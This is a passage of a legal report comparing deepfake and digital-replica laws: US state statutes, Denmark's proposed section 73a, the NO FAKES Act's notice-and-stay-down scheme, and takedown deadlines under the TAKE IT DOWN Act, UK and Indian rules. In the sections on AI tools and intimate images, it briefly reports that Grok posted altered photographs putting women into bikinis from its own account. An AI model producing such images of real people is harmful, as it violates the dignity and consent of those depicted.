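| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Photograph, name, likeness and voice, real or simulated | Users, publishers, providers of tools made for the purpose | Knowledge for users and publishers; the tool clause turns on primary purpose | Injunction, actual damages, profits | News, commentary, satire, portrayals that do not pose as authentic recordings |
| California, AB 2602 | Highly realistic computer-made voice or likeness in a new performance | Nobody directly; the contract clause fails | None | Clause unenforceable | Uses consistent with the contracted work; qualified lawyer or union representation |
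| California, AB 1836 | Digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film or recording | Producers and distributors | None stated | Greater of $10,000 or actual damages | News, satire, documentary and biographical uses, fleeting uses |
| New York, dead performers | Replica realistic enough to pass for the performer | Users of the replica | None in the 2021 text | Greater of $2,000 or losses, plus profits | Parody, news, documentary and biographical works |
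| New York, synthetic performers | Human-looking AI figure who is nobody in particular | Advertisers | Actual knowledge | Civil penalty of $1,000, then $5,000 | Audio advertisements, AI translation, advertisements for some creative works |
| Illinois, Right of Publicity Act | Replica that a reasonable person would take for the individual | Distributors and those who facilitate them | Actual knowledge | Greater of $1,000 or losses and profits; punitive damages if wilful | News, commentary, satire and similar uses |

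The exceptions for biographical works in Tennessee and California draw a sensible line. A film may portray a real singer, and may invent scenes, unless its makers intend viewers to think it is an authentic recording of the singer and viewers do think so. This distinguishes a drama about a politician from a fake news bulletin, although a claimant has to prove the maker's intent.

The statutes' knowledge requirements matter more to victims than their definitions do. In Tennessee and Illinois, a distributor who honestly believes that a singer approved a track is safe from liability until somebody tells them otherwise, so a written complaint is often the first practical step toward a lawsuit. The statutes do not require platforms to answer that complaint within a fixed time. The federal NO FAKES Act would add such a duty, and Manfredi (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*,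 reports that the bill passed the committee in June 2026.

The UK has only consulted on the issue. In its December 2024 consultation on copyright and AI, the government asked whether existing law protects people well enough against digital replicas, but it did not draft an image right. A living person in England still depends mostly on the law of passing off, which Eddie Irvine and Rihanna used.

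### Denmark's bill

Denmark's proposal comes from a political agreement of 26 June 2025 between the three parties then in government and six others. Nearly all the detail available in English is from the draft Denmark later sent to the European Commission, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*. Press accounts of the bill that reached parliament in October 2026 describe the same two protections, though some wording may have changed.

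The general protection, in a proposed section 73a, would forbid anyone to make available to the public a realistic digitally generated imitation of a person's physical characteristics without that person's consent. The right would apply only when all of these conditions are met.

"Digitally generated" covers content made by any technical means. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, notes that this is broader than the EU AI Act's definition of a deepfake, which covers only content that AI has generated or manipulated. An edit made by hand in video software would therefore count.

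An imitation is "realistic" if it is likely to be confused with the real person. In the ministry's examples, an imitation with discreet fangs or elven ears might still be realistic, but one with neon green skin and pink eyes would not. A digital portrait that looks like a painting also falls outside the definition, since nobody would mistake it for a recording.

"Physical characteristics" include appearance, voice and movements. One of them is enough if it would cause confusion by itself, as a distinctive voice might. The statute thus settles a question that English and Japanese courts have left open.

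The phrase "available to the public" leaves out private creation. It probably also leaves out a caller who clones a daughter's voice to frighten her parents, because only the parents hear it. China's code, by contrast, forbids making the image.

The draft does not require fame, commercial purpose, intent or proof of harm, so even someone who carelessly reposts a fake would infringe the right. It would protect foreigners as well as Danes, so Martin Wolf could rely on it against a scam advertisement shown in Denmark. Protection would last until 50 years after the end of the year of death, compared with ten years after death under Germany's image statute.

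The ministry lists many existing Danish rules that apply to such fakes. Section 264e of the Criminal Code punishes identity theft, including sharing material that improperly manipulates someone's appearance, with a fine or up to six months in prison. Marketing law covers commercial uses of a person's image. The Supreme Court recognised in a 1965 case about the actor Buster Larsen that such uses need consent, and in 2010 it accepted that publishing someone's picture unlawfully can justify compensation. Section 73a adds a rule under which a victim need not show that the manipulation was improper, that the uploader acted intentionally, or that the use was commercial.

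The consequences would be milder, though. Breaking section 73a would not be a crime. The victim could seek compensation in the civil courts, and a court could order the imitation removed from the medium that carries it.

Performers would get an additional right in section 65a. Danish law already stops people from recording a singer's performance or publishing the recording without consent, but it does not stop them from imitating it. The ministry points out that the notes to a 2002 amendment expressly confirmed this gap. Section 65a would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of a performance, again until 50 years after the performer's death. The draft would also extend performers' rights to artists whose acts are not performances of a literary or artistic work, such as jugglers and acrobats. Unlike section 73a, this protection would cover only nationals and residents of the European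 Economic Area.

Section 73a exempts imitations that are mainly satire, parody, or criticism of power or society, unless they are misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or essential interests. The draft also adopts copyright's rule on news reporting. According to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), the October bill keeps the satire exemption and its exception for misinformation.

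### How a Danish victim would use it

The ministry expects few lawsuits. It wants the rules mainly to support reports under the Digital Services Act, so a victim would typically begin by reporting the clip to the platform and citing section 73a. She would have to show that the clip looks real, that it depicts her and that she did not agree to it, all of which are easier to establish than defamation.

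The Danish culture ministry (Kulturministeriet) writes in its text of the 2025 agreement that the Danish supervisor and the European Commission can fine a service that fails to respond to reports of illegal content. It also acknowledges that the rules would apply only in Denmark. A platform could therefore hide a fake clip of a Danish politician from users in Denmark while leaving it visible in Sweden.

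Under the Danish draft, an imitation clearly labelled as digitally generated will not ordinarily cause confusion, and so will not ordinarily break section 73a. But Article 50 of the AI Act requires the operator of an AI system to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Communia (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, reports that the Commission noticed that obeying this rule might therefore defeat the Danish protection, which seems contrary to the protection's purpose.

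A label does much to prevent deception, the ministry's main worry when it writes about democracy and trust, but it does not help a person whom the labelled clip humiliates. A victim of a labelled intimate deepfake could still rely on section 264e, which applies whether or not viewers are fooled, and could report the clip on that ground. Someone shown in a labelled clip that is degrading but not sexual would have a harder time, because she would have to argue that the manipulation was improper.

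B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that Zenia Stampe, the culture minister, found that somebody had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She said that seeing such a clip still felt like a violation, even if it ended with the word "satire" or appeared on a satire page. The draft law would probably allow that video if it was clearly labelled. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it.

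### Is it law yet?

Many web pages in 2025 and early 2026 wrongly described Denmark's right as already in force. Repeated changes to its planned starting date help explain the confusion.

Denmark's consultation draft of July 2025, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, gave a start date of 31 March 2026. That autumn, Foged (2025) noted in *Report on copyright and AI* that the bill was on the government's legislative programme but parliament had not received it. Denmark first had to notify the Commission, because EU countries must submit draft rules on online services in advance so that the Commission and other governments can object to barriers in the single market. Kulturministeriet's *Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025) is dated 31 October 2025, and the accompanying draft moved the start date to 1 July 2026.

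The Commission replied on 3 February 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Denmark* (2026) calls the reply an opinion, but gives its legal basis as Article 5(2) of the notification directive. That article provides for comments, which a government must take into account as far as possible but which cannot block a law. The July date still passed without a law.

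Stampe introduced the bill on 8 October 2026. Her party, the Social Liberals, was outside the government when it signed the 2025 agreement. She told reporters she hoped the bill would take effect on 1 January 2027. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026), also published on 8 October, reported that parliament still had to approve it. Nine parties backed the 2025 agreement, so approval is likely, but until parliament adopts the bill, Danish victims have only the older rules.

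### Is copyright law the wrong place?

News reports often inaccurately summarised the plan as giving Danes copyright in their own faces, but there is a real dispute about why the government chose to amend the Copyright Act at all.

Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch professor of copyright law, argued in an August 2025 article on the Kluwer Copyright Blog that Denmark had the right idea in the wrong legal framework. In *Spørgsmål 26* (2025), the Danish parliament's culture committee put his criticism to the minister, observing that copyright traditionally exists to help people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, whereas this bill exists to stop sharing. Communia also regards copyright as the wrong framework. The underlying point, as in German and French law, is that a face is part of a person and nobody created it as a work.

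The ministry's draft puts the general protection in the Copyright Act because it is closely related to the new protection for performers and because the Act already regulates much of the material used to make imitations, such as photographs and recordings. *Deepfakes*, a guest post on The IPKat, accepts that the subject belongs with personality rights but argues that putting a rule in the Copyright Act does not make it a copyright.

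That reply is largely right for ordinary people. The draft exempts section 73a from the act's criminal penalties and from Denmark's system of collective licensing, on the ground that the characteristics it protects are bound up with the personality. It also proposes to rename the statute the act on copyright "etc.". Germany's image right of 1907 is a precedent, since it began in a statute on copyright in art and photography but is not regarded as copyright in a person's face.

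Some features do look borrowed, though. The ministry justifies 50 years of protection after death by citing the offence that fakes can cause to survivors and the danger of misinformation. Those reasons would equally support 20 years or 70, and 50 years matches the term for performers' rights. The draft also lets people transfer by agreement both the consent and the right to use the imitation later, which could easily lead to the loss of control that Rothman warns about.

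The objection is strongest on platform duties. The Digital Services Act covers all illegal content, so a civil statute separate from copyright law would have been enough to let people report fakes under it. Copyright law does add a link to Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which requires large services that host users' uploads to make best efforts to keep out protected material that rights holders have identified. In practice, this means using filters.

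The Commission objected to that link. According to Communia, it warned that the Danish measure would in effect oblige services to filter for realistic imitations of performances, which would stretch the article too far and could disrupt the single market. Such filtering would also be technically difficult, because a filter compares an upload with files the rights holder has supplied, and a new song in a cloned voice matches none of them. The service would have to judge whether one voice resembles another, and it would inevitably block some honest singers.

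This criticism concerns section 65a, so Denmark could drop the filtering link and keep most of the protection it promises to everyone else. A more basic objection is that the general right is unnecessary. The Dutch government took that view in September 2025, when the justice minister, Foort van Oosten, told parliament that existing Dutch law was sufficient, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Cabinet* (2025). In Denmark at least, the existing rules leave a gap for realistic, non-commercial fakes shared carelessly, without the intent that the identity theft offence requires. Closing that gap would matter most if platforms refuse to act on reports based on the vaguer older rules.

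## How would the NO FAKES Act join a likeness right to a takedown duty?

The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe), a bill before the US Congress, would combine a likeness right and a takedown duty in one federal statute. People could license or refuse digital replicas of themselves, and an online service that ignored a valid complaint could owe the depicted person money. Denmark's bill would create a right against digital imitations but leave a separate EU law to make platforms answer complaints about them. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported the current US text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), on 24 June 2026 as a substitute for the sponsors' May version.

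### A property right that stays with the person

The right covers a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation of a person's voice or appearance that others can readily identify. It applies if the person never gave the performance, or if somebody has materially changed the fundamental character of one they did give. It does not cover remixes and remasters that the copyright holder has authorised. It also does not cover human mimicry, so Bette Midler would still have to rely on judge-made law against an advertiser who hired an impersonator.

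Everyone, famous or not, would have the right. The bill calls it property, but nobody could sell it during their lifetime, and the committee added that creditors could not take it through bankruptcy, a lien or a court order. A creditor's request for the new federal right, like Fred Goldman's for O. J. Simpson's right of publicity, would therefore fail.

People could still license their replicas, including exclusively, which meets Judge Frank's point that a ballplayer must be able to grant exclusive rights to sell his likeness. The sponsors want a market in authorised replicas. At a 2025 hearing transcribed by Tech Policy Press, Senator Amy Klobuchar praised the country singer Randy Travis's use of AI. But a licence from a living person could last at most ten years. It would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity and carry the person's own signature.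 The May version would also have let an authorised representative, such as a manager, sign.

California's AB 2602 lets a vague clause bind an actor who had a suitable lawyer. The federal NO FAKES Act would require a specific description even if the actor had such a lawyer, though it exempts licences under a union agreement that deals with replicas. A minor's licence would need a court's approval, could last at most five years and would end when the minor turned 18.

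Two provisions soften the effect on studios. After a licence ran out, a company could keep using a replica it had made under that licence. A film could therefore stay on sale, but the studio could not generate a new performance. The bill also imposes no liability for conduct that an older contract covers, so it would not help a background actor who signed away a body scan in 2022.

After death the right passes to heirs, who can sell it. It lasts ten years from the death, and the holder can renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years. To renew, the holder must show authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years and file a notice with the Copyright Office. This is easy for estates with a catalogue, because the committee's text counts the continued sale of an old recording as use. A singer's heirs could keep renewing as long as her albums stayed on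 streaming services, while protection for most private people would lapse after ten years.

The right would also cover people who have already died. For example, whoever holds Elvis Presley's rights could register within 90 days of the act taking effect and, with regular renewals, control replicas of him until 2047.

### One fake, from complaint to lawsuit

Suppose a user of a video platform uploads a clip in which a replica of a family doctor recommends a diet pill. The platform would not yet be liable to her, because a service that hosts users' uploads would become liable only if it had received a valid notice or court order about the material, or had wilfully avoided receiving one.

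The doctor can send her notice without a lawyer or a court order, to an agent the platform has registered with the Copyright Office. She signs it, physically or electronically, identifies herself and the clip, and gives her contact details. She also states that she believes in good faith that nobody authorised the replica and that none of the bill's exclusions, such as the one for satire, applies.

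The platform must then remove the clip "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and promptly tell both her and the uploader. The bill sets no deadline in hours, so a court would have to decide afterwards whether the platform took too long. A large company with overnight staff would presumably have less time than a small forum.

Removing a clip also triggers a stay-down duty, under which the platform must take down later uploads that match the clip's digital fingerprint, a code that software computes from a file. The bill requires a fingerprint specific enough for the platform to be effectively certain that it will not confuse two different files. A cryptographic hash, the simplest kind, changes completely if someone trims a second from the video or saves it at lower quality. The platform may choose a technique that tolerates small edits, but the near-certainty requirement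 discourages loose matching.

The doctor would therefore have to report many altered copies one by one. She would also have to report copies that were already online when the platform processed her notice, because the matching duty applies only to later uploads. However, exact matching spares the platform from judging whether one voice resembles another, the kind of judgment that worried the European Commission about filtering under the Danish bill.

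The matching duty would apply to sites that mainly host users' uploads and to the parts of music services that accept user uploads. Search engines, advertising networks, app stores and cloud storage companies could register for the same protection from liability, but they would have to remove only what a notice identifies. Most of them would also need a policy of closing repeat violators' accounts.

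The uploader can object by counter-notice, which requires much more than the doctor's notice did. The uploader must sign it by hand in front of a notary, whereas the Digital Millennium Copyright Act accepts an electronic signature. They must also supply an address and telephone number and accept the authority of a federal court. They must declare under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake because the clip is not a replica, the doctor authorised it, or an exclusion or other defence applies. An uploader who relies on an exclusion or defence must briefly explain why it applies.

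Even a counter-notice that meets every requirement does not oblige the platform to restore the clip. If the platform receives a counter-notice and "opts to" restore the material, it must send the doctor a copy and wait at least 14 days. If she sues, it must take the clip down or keep it down. Under the copyright act, by contrast, a service that wants protection against claims by the uploader has to restore the material. The NO FAKES Act sets no deadline for restoring a clip, and it gives the uploader no claim against a platform that leaves a lawful clip down.

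A platform that restored the clip by the rules would keep its protection. But restoring a clip takes staff time and leaving it down costs almost nothing, so platforms would probably ignore many valid objections from uploaders whose videos earn the platform little money.

Whether or not the uploader objects, the doctor can ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the uploader. She files her notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration that she will use the information only to protect her rights under the act. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena without a judge first considering whether the clip is unlawful, so the procedure could also unmask an anonymous satirist. The subpoena may produce nothing useful, since the platform only has to hand over what it has, which might be a throwaway email address.

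If she finds the uploader, she has three years to sue from when she discovered the fake or should have discovered it. She must show that the uploader knew, or wilfully avoided knowing, that the clip was an unauthorised replica. This is easy to prove against the person who made it, but harder against a patient who shared it in good faith. Someone who takes the clip down promptly after learning the truth is not liable. A parent can sue for a child, and a record company can sue over a replica of a singer who records exclusively for it, as in Tennessee.

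### What each defendant would owe

A successful claimant could recover her losses plus the defendant's profits, or a fixed amount if that is larger.

| Defendant | Fixed amount for a fake | Fixed amount for a prohibited tool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| Online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |
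| Any other company | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |

A platform that followed every step would owe the doctor nothing. The $25,000 figure applies to a service that tried to run the system properly but still failed in her case, perhaps because an employee wrongly rejected her notice. A service that has not tried pays for each display, up to a cap of $750,000, which it reaches at 150 displays. If courts count each viewing as a display, a popular clip would quickly pass that number. A platform's effort to comply could therefore change what it owes for one video by a factor of 30. A platform that fails to register an agent within 90 days is presumed not to have made that effort.

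A platform that has a registered agent and reasonably believed the clip was not a digital replica would owe only actual damages. This relief would cover a platform that took the clip for genuine footage, but not one that knew it was a replica and reasonably took it for parody, because the relief does not extend to mistakes about the exclusions. A cautious company would therefore remove a doubtful parody.

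The court could also order the defendant to stop, and could award punitive damages for deliberate wrongdoing. It would have to award reasonable legal fees to a winning claimant, but to a winning defendant only if the claimant had sued in bad faith. The fees matter more to the doctor than the $5,000, since few lawyers would take a federal case for a share of that sum.

Under the NO FAKES Act, anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a takedown notice would owe at least $25,000 per notice, and more if the other side's losses and legal costs were higher. Failing to consider in good faith whether an exclusion applied, such as the one for satire, would count as a knowing misrepresentation. The Copyright Act lets the victim of a false notice recover losses but sets no minimum, so most such claims aren't worth bringing.

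The same $25,000 applies to counter-notices, so an individual who posts a fake and then lies in a counter-notice could owe five times as much for the lie as for the fake. This should discourage scammers with assets in the US, but it may also frighten an honest uploader who is unsure whether a joke counts as parody.

### Labels and exclusions

Labelling a clip as AI-generated or unauthorised would be no defence, so the uploader of the diet-pill clip would be liable even with a label. Under the Danish draft, a clear label will usually defeat the claim. The American rule suits a right to control one's likeness, and it also protects people humiliated by a labelled clip that deceives nobody.

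The bill instead protects speech through exclusions for news reports to which the replica is relevant, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, fleeting uses, and documentary or biographical works, including those with some fiction. A biographical work loses the exclusion if it gives the false impression of being an authentic recording in which the person took part, so a label might still help a film-maker. None of the exclusions, including the one for satire, applies to a replica that depicts sexually explicit conduct, such as an intimate deepfake.

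The committee also added an exemption from liability for anyone who generates an imaginary face that happens to look like a real person. The exemption would apply only if that person lacks public recognition or their likeness lacks commercial value, and a disclaimer about resemblance would not count as evidence of coincidence. According to ArcaMax, the committee adopted its amendment without objection.

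### Why most AI tools would escape

A company would be liable for a tool only if the tool's makers designed it primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", if it had little commercial use beyond producing them, or if the company promoted it for producing them. The company would also have to know about the violation or wilfully avoid knowing, but for an online service that hosts other people's tools, a notice would be enough.

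A website that sells ready-made voice models of named singers meets the first test. An app that generates nude images of whoever appears in an uploaded photograph probably does not, even though nearly everyone it depicts would object, because its makers did not build it around any identified person. Makers of general image, voice and video models face even less legal risk because, under the bill, offering such a tool does not make a company liable for the replicas that users publish with it.

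That protection covers supplying a tool but not publishing its output, so Grok would remain a hard case. Grok posted the altered photographs from its own account. But the bill treats material that a service places online at a user's direction as user-uploaded, and X could argue that this covers each picture because a user had asked for it. If a court agreed, X would have no obligation until the woman in the picture sent a notice.

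The fixed damages for tools also look odd, because a site whose primary function is to distribute prohibited tools would owe less than an app store that made no effort to comply. Such a site does not count as an "online service", so it cannot use the safe harbour, but it is also not subject to the $750,000 figure, which applies only to online services. It would owe a fixed $25,000 per product. To recover more, a singer suing the site would have to rely on its profits and on punitive damages.

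### What would happen to state laws

The bill would override state claims that protect a person's voice or likeness against digital replicas in an "expressive work", a term it does not define. But states could keep any law on digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025, and any law from before that date on tools that make them. They could also continue to pass laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

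Tennessee's ELVIS Act would therefore survive, as would the Illinois amendment and California's two statutes, which took effect just before the cut-off. New York's law on dead performers is less secure. It dates from 2021, but the legislature rewrote the part on consent in December 2025, and a film studio could argue that federal law overrides the new version. For ordinary fakes in songs, films and similar works, the cut-off would stop other states from adding protections. Platforms would still have to deal with both the national right and the surviving state rights.

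### Why the "intellectual property" label matters

A clause in the act would require courts to treat it as a law "pertaining to intellectual property" for the purposes of Section 230. Without that clause, a platform that ignored the doctor's notice could argue that it was immune because a user had supplied the clip. Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, but it never defines it, which led the Ninth and Third Circuits to disagree about whether the term covers state rights of publicity.

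In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites that had allegedly stolen its pictures. One of its claims relied on California's right of publicity. The Ninth Circuit limited Section 230's intellectual property exception to federal law because state laws differ widely in what they protect, while a website reaches every state. If each state could decide what counts as intellectual property, the immunity would shrink to whatever was allowed by the state that protected websites least.

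In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit ruled two to one for the television presenter Karen Hepp. The majority relied on the wording of the exception, which preserves "any law" about intellectual property and does not mention federal law. It also reasoned that Pennsylvania's right of publicity protects the commercial value of a person's identity, much as trademark law protects the value of a brand.

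The Third Circuit's reading is closer to the words of the statute, while the Ninth Circuit's is closer to its purpose of sparing websites from fifty sets of state rules. The NO FAKES right would pass both tests because it would be federal and Congress would have classified it as intellectual property, so victims in Los Angeles and Philadelphia could sue a platform on the same terms.

However, the clause covers only the new right, so a claim against a platform under the Illinois act would still depend on which court heard it. Most victims would therefore rely on the federal right against the platform and add state claims mainly against the person who posted the fake.

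The label also affects the older dispute about whether likeness rights protect property or dignity. A claim for hurt feelings, like the one New York created in 1903, does not fit easily within Section 230's exception for intellectual property. So treating a likeness as property is the easiest way past Section 230, even for a teenager whose likeness has no market value. Congress could instead add an exception for replicas to Section 230, as it did for sex trafficking in 2018, but that would reopen a debate about the whole immunity, and that debate has defeated many other bills.

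### Where the bill stands

Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* lists a discussion draft in 2023, bills in 2024 and 2025, and the current bill, which sponsors introduced in both chambers on 20 May 2026 as S. 4591 and H.R. 8915. The Senate bill began with 16 sponsors, eight from each party. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, has endorsed it, according to Representative Maria Salazar's office. Donaldson (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on 18 June.

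The bill then stalled in the full Senate. On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a lead sponsor, asked to pass it by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas objected, though he had supported the bill in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he thought it was not ready because of its possible effect on satire and on AI images like those President Trump shares. Before the committee vote, civil-liberties groups had raised a related objection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) called the bill another layer of internet censorship.

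Chris Coons of Delaware, the bill's other lead sponsor in the Senate, replied that it had already been through hearings, technical review and committee amendment. The dispute was also about legislative strategy. Raw Story describes a failed effort to include the bill in a larger package with children's online safety rules and limits on state AI laws. Cruz had told Trump during the summer that the package could not realistically pass the Senate.

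The sponsors can still seek an ordinary vote, but that takes scarce floor time and usually needs 60 senators to end debate, and the House would have to pass the same text. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires, and the sponsors of the NO FAKES Act would have to introduce it again. If the Act passed before then, it would take effect 180 days after the president signed it.

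## What must platforms do when a fake is reported?

While the NO FAKES Act is pending in Congress, people who find a fake of themselves online have to rely on existing removal rules, which differ sharply between countries. Suppose a classmate has posted a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl, and someone else has posted a fake news bulletin like the one that announced Catherine Connolly's withdrawal from the Irish presidential election. In the US, a platform must remove the picture within 48 hours of a valid request but has no federal duty to remove the bulletin. In India, it must remove either within two hours if the person depicted complains. In the UK, the 48-hour limit also applies to the picture, but the platform has to remove the bulletin only if posting it was a crime. EU law sets no fixed deadline for either, but platforms are expected to act once they know that a fake is illegal.

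### The United States: 48 hours for intimate images

The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) punishes anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate deepfake, with up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and up to three if it shows a minor. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the picture is not a matter of public concern. The Act also requires platforms to remove an intimate picture of an identifiable person if somebody published it without that person's consent, whether or not those conditions are met. A schoolgirl can therefore get a deepfake of herself taken down without showing that the classmate who posted it committed a crime.

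Only the person depicted, or somebody authorised to act for them, can start the process. A teacher who finds the picture would need authorisation from the girl or her parents. The request must be in writing and include contact details, a signature (electronic or otherwise) and enough information for the platform to find the picture. It must also include a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any information that would help the platform check. The act does not require an oath or proof of identity.

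The platform must then remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving the request. Within the same 48 hours, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". A cropped or mirrored version is presumably not identical, so she would have to report it separately. The act also does not clearly cover a copy uploaded a week later. The NO FAKES Act's stay-down duty would cover that copy if its digital fingerprint matched.

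The act has no counter-notice process for an uploader to object to a removal, which raises a problem for lawful speech. It also protects a platform from any claim over a removal made in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. The schoolgirl has no appeal either. If the platform ignores her, she can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, but the act gives her no right to sue the platform.

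The FTC (2026) began enforcing these rules on 19 May 2026, a year after the act became law, and opened a website for complaints. The week before, its chairman had written to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit and X, to remind them of the deadline. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's guidance to businesses. If the FTC counted each neglected request as a violation, a platform that neglected 1,000 could owe about $53 million. But the act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply", so a company with a sound system would have a defence if it occasionally missed a deadline.

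The rules cover public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for material from users, including messages, and sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. They exclude email, broadband providers and sites that mostly publish their own selection of content, such as a newspaper with a comment section. A search engine does not fit the definition, so a link to the schoolgirl's picture may still appear in search results after the platform has removed the picture.

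The act defines an intimate image more narrowly than many victims would expect. Its definition, taken from a 2022 statute, roughly covers bare genitals, a woman's bare nipples and sexual acts. Many of the Grok pictures that put women into bikinis in early 2026 would fall outside it. So would a cloned voice in a fake sexual recording, because the act covers only visual material. X would still have a duty to act on qualifying pictures that Grok posted from its own account, because the duty applies to anything published on the platform, whether Grok or a user supplied it.

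### The United Kingdom: 48 hours since June 2026

The UK's 48-hour rule has been in force since 29 June 2026. It is section 100 of the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which amended the Online Safety Act. The Online Safety Act already required platforms to take down illegal content swiftly once they knew about it, and treated sharing an intimate image without consent as a priority offence, the category that carries the strictest duties. The new section sets an outer limit of 48 hours for taking down intimate images shared without consent.

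As in the US, only the person depicted or someone acting for them can make a report that starts the platform's deadline. The report does not need a signature, but the person making it must declare that the content is an intimate image covered by the law, that they are its subject or acting for its subject, that they are reporting in good faith, and that what they say is true as far as they know. They must also give contact details and enough information to identify the content. Ministers can add further requirements by regulation.

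The platform has 48 hours to remove the content unless it considers that the content does not qualify or that the person reporting it is neither the subject nor their representative. This gives the platform more room to refuse than the American act does, because content qualifies only if sharing it is a criminal offence, which depends partly on consent. Under the Online Safety Act's general rule, the platform does not need proof of an offence, only reasonable grounds to infer one from the information it has.

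The British offence covers images that only appear to show a person, including deepfakes. It also covers pictures of people in their underwear, so a fake picture of a woman in her underwear can qualify in the UK when it would not in the US. Search engines must also comply with the British rule, and they have the same 48 hours to stop users from finding the reported image.

Platforms must remove copies that they identify as "the same, or substantially the same". A slightly cropped version should count, which makes this wording more useful to victims than the American "identical". But removal still depends on the platform noticing the copy, and the 48 hours run from the original report, so the clause may not cover later uploads. The UK government hopes to close that gap with a register of intimate images, and has promised that victims will have to report an image only once. According to Osborne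 Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), ministers can require companies to take down content recorded on the register and prevent users from encountering it, with penalties of up to £3 million. Until ministers make the regulations that set up the register, victims have to report an image to each platform separately.

Every platform must run an expedited complaints procedure for victims whose reports fail. Uploaders get only the ordinary procedure that the Online Safety Act already required for posts removed as illegal, though this is more than American uploaders get.

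The law requires "proportionate systems and processes" designed to meet the deadline, so one late removal does not by itself prove a breach. Ofcom must show that the system was inadequate. It can fine a company up to 10% of its global annual revenue, and in serious cases services can be blocked in the UK.

Ministers added a criminal sanction after Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer, pressed for tougher rules. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, telling the House of Lords that senior executives could be personally liable. Ofcom must first investigate, find a breach and issue a confirmation decision, a formal ruling that can order specific steps. The crime is disobeying an intimate-image requirement in that ruling without a reasonable excuse, so missing the deadline for acting on a victim's report is not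 in itself a crime.

Companies already have to obey the rule, but Ofcom has not finished explaining how. Ofcom (2026) said in September that it would consult by the end of the year on changes to its codes of practice to reflect the 48-hour limit. Meanwhile, it can enforce the older duty to remove content swiftly. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) describes investigations opened on 26 October into two unnamed pornography services, partly over how quickly they take down such images.

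### India: two hours for impersonation

India sets removal deadlines in its Information Technology Rules, which platforms must follow to keep their safe harbour for users' posts. The government shortened these deadlines in February 2026. Most news coverage, including *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026), reported a three-hour limit, which applies to demands from the authorities. A different deadline applies when the person in the fake complains.

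| What the platform receives | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images of the person | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about certain other harmful, unlawful or misleading content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

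The two-hour limit comes from Rule 3(2)(b), which covers impersonation "in an electronic form", including morphed images, without requiring anything sexual. A fake investment tip or a cloned voice can therefore qualify as well as a fake nude. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* also treats impersonation as a category of its own. Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* lists it alongside nudity, sexual acts, morphed images and sexual deepfakes, which could give the impression that the whole rule is about sex.

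India's two-hour limit applies only if the complaint comes from the person depicted or somebody acting for them. It would apply if Martin Wolf complained about an advertisement in which a replica of him gave investment advice. If a reader who had lost money complained, the platform would have 36 hours or a week, depending on how it classified the complaint. The platform must let people give details or a link when they complain, and the rule doesn't require a sworn statement.

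The platform needs to decide only whether the content appears at first sight to fall into one of the categories. If it does, the platform must take "all reasonable and practicable" measures to remove it. That wording softens the deadline slightly, but two hours is still very little time, particularly for a small company that receives a complaint at three in the morning. A platform may be able to recognise a nude picture that quickly, but it will often struggle to tell an unauthorised replica from one that an actor has licensed.

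Under the official route, a court or an authorised official decides that the content is unlawful, and the platform has three hours to comply. This can help a candidate when the electoral authorities act for them, but it also lets the government get content removed without a complaint from the person depicted. Platforms must also act promptly when they discover unlawful synthetic content themselves, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content, takedown timelines reduced*.

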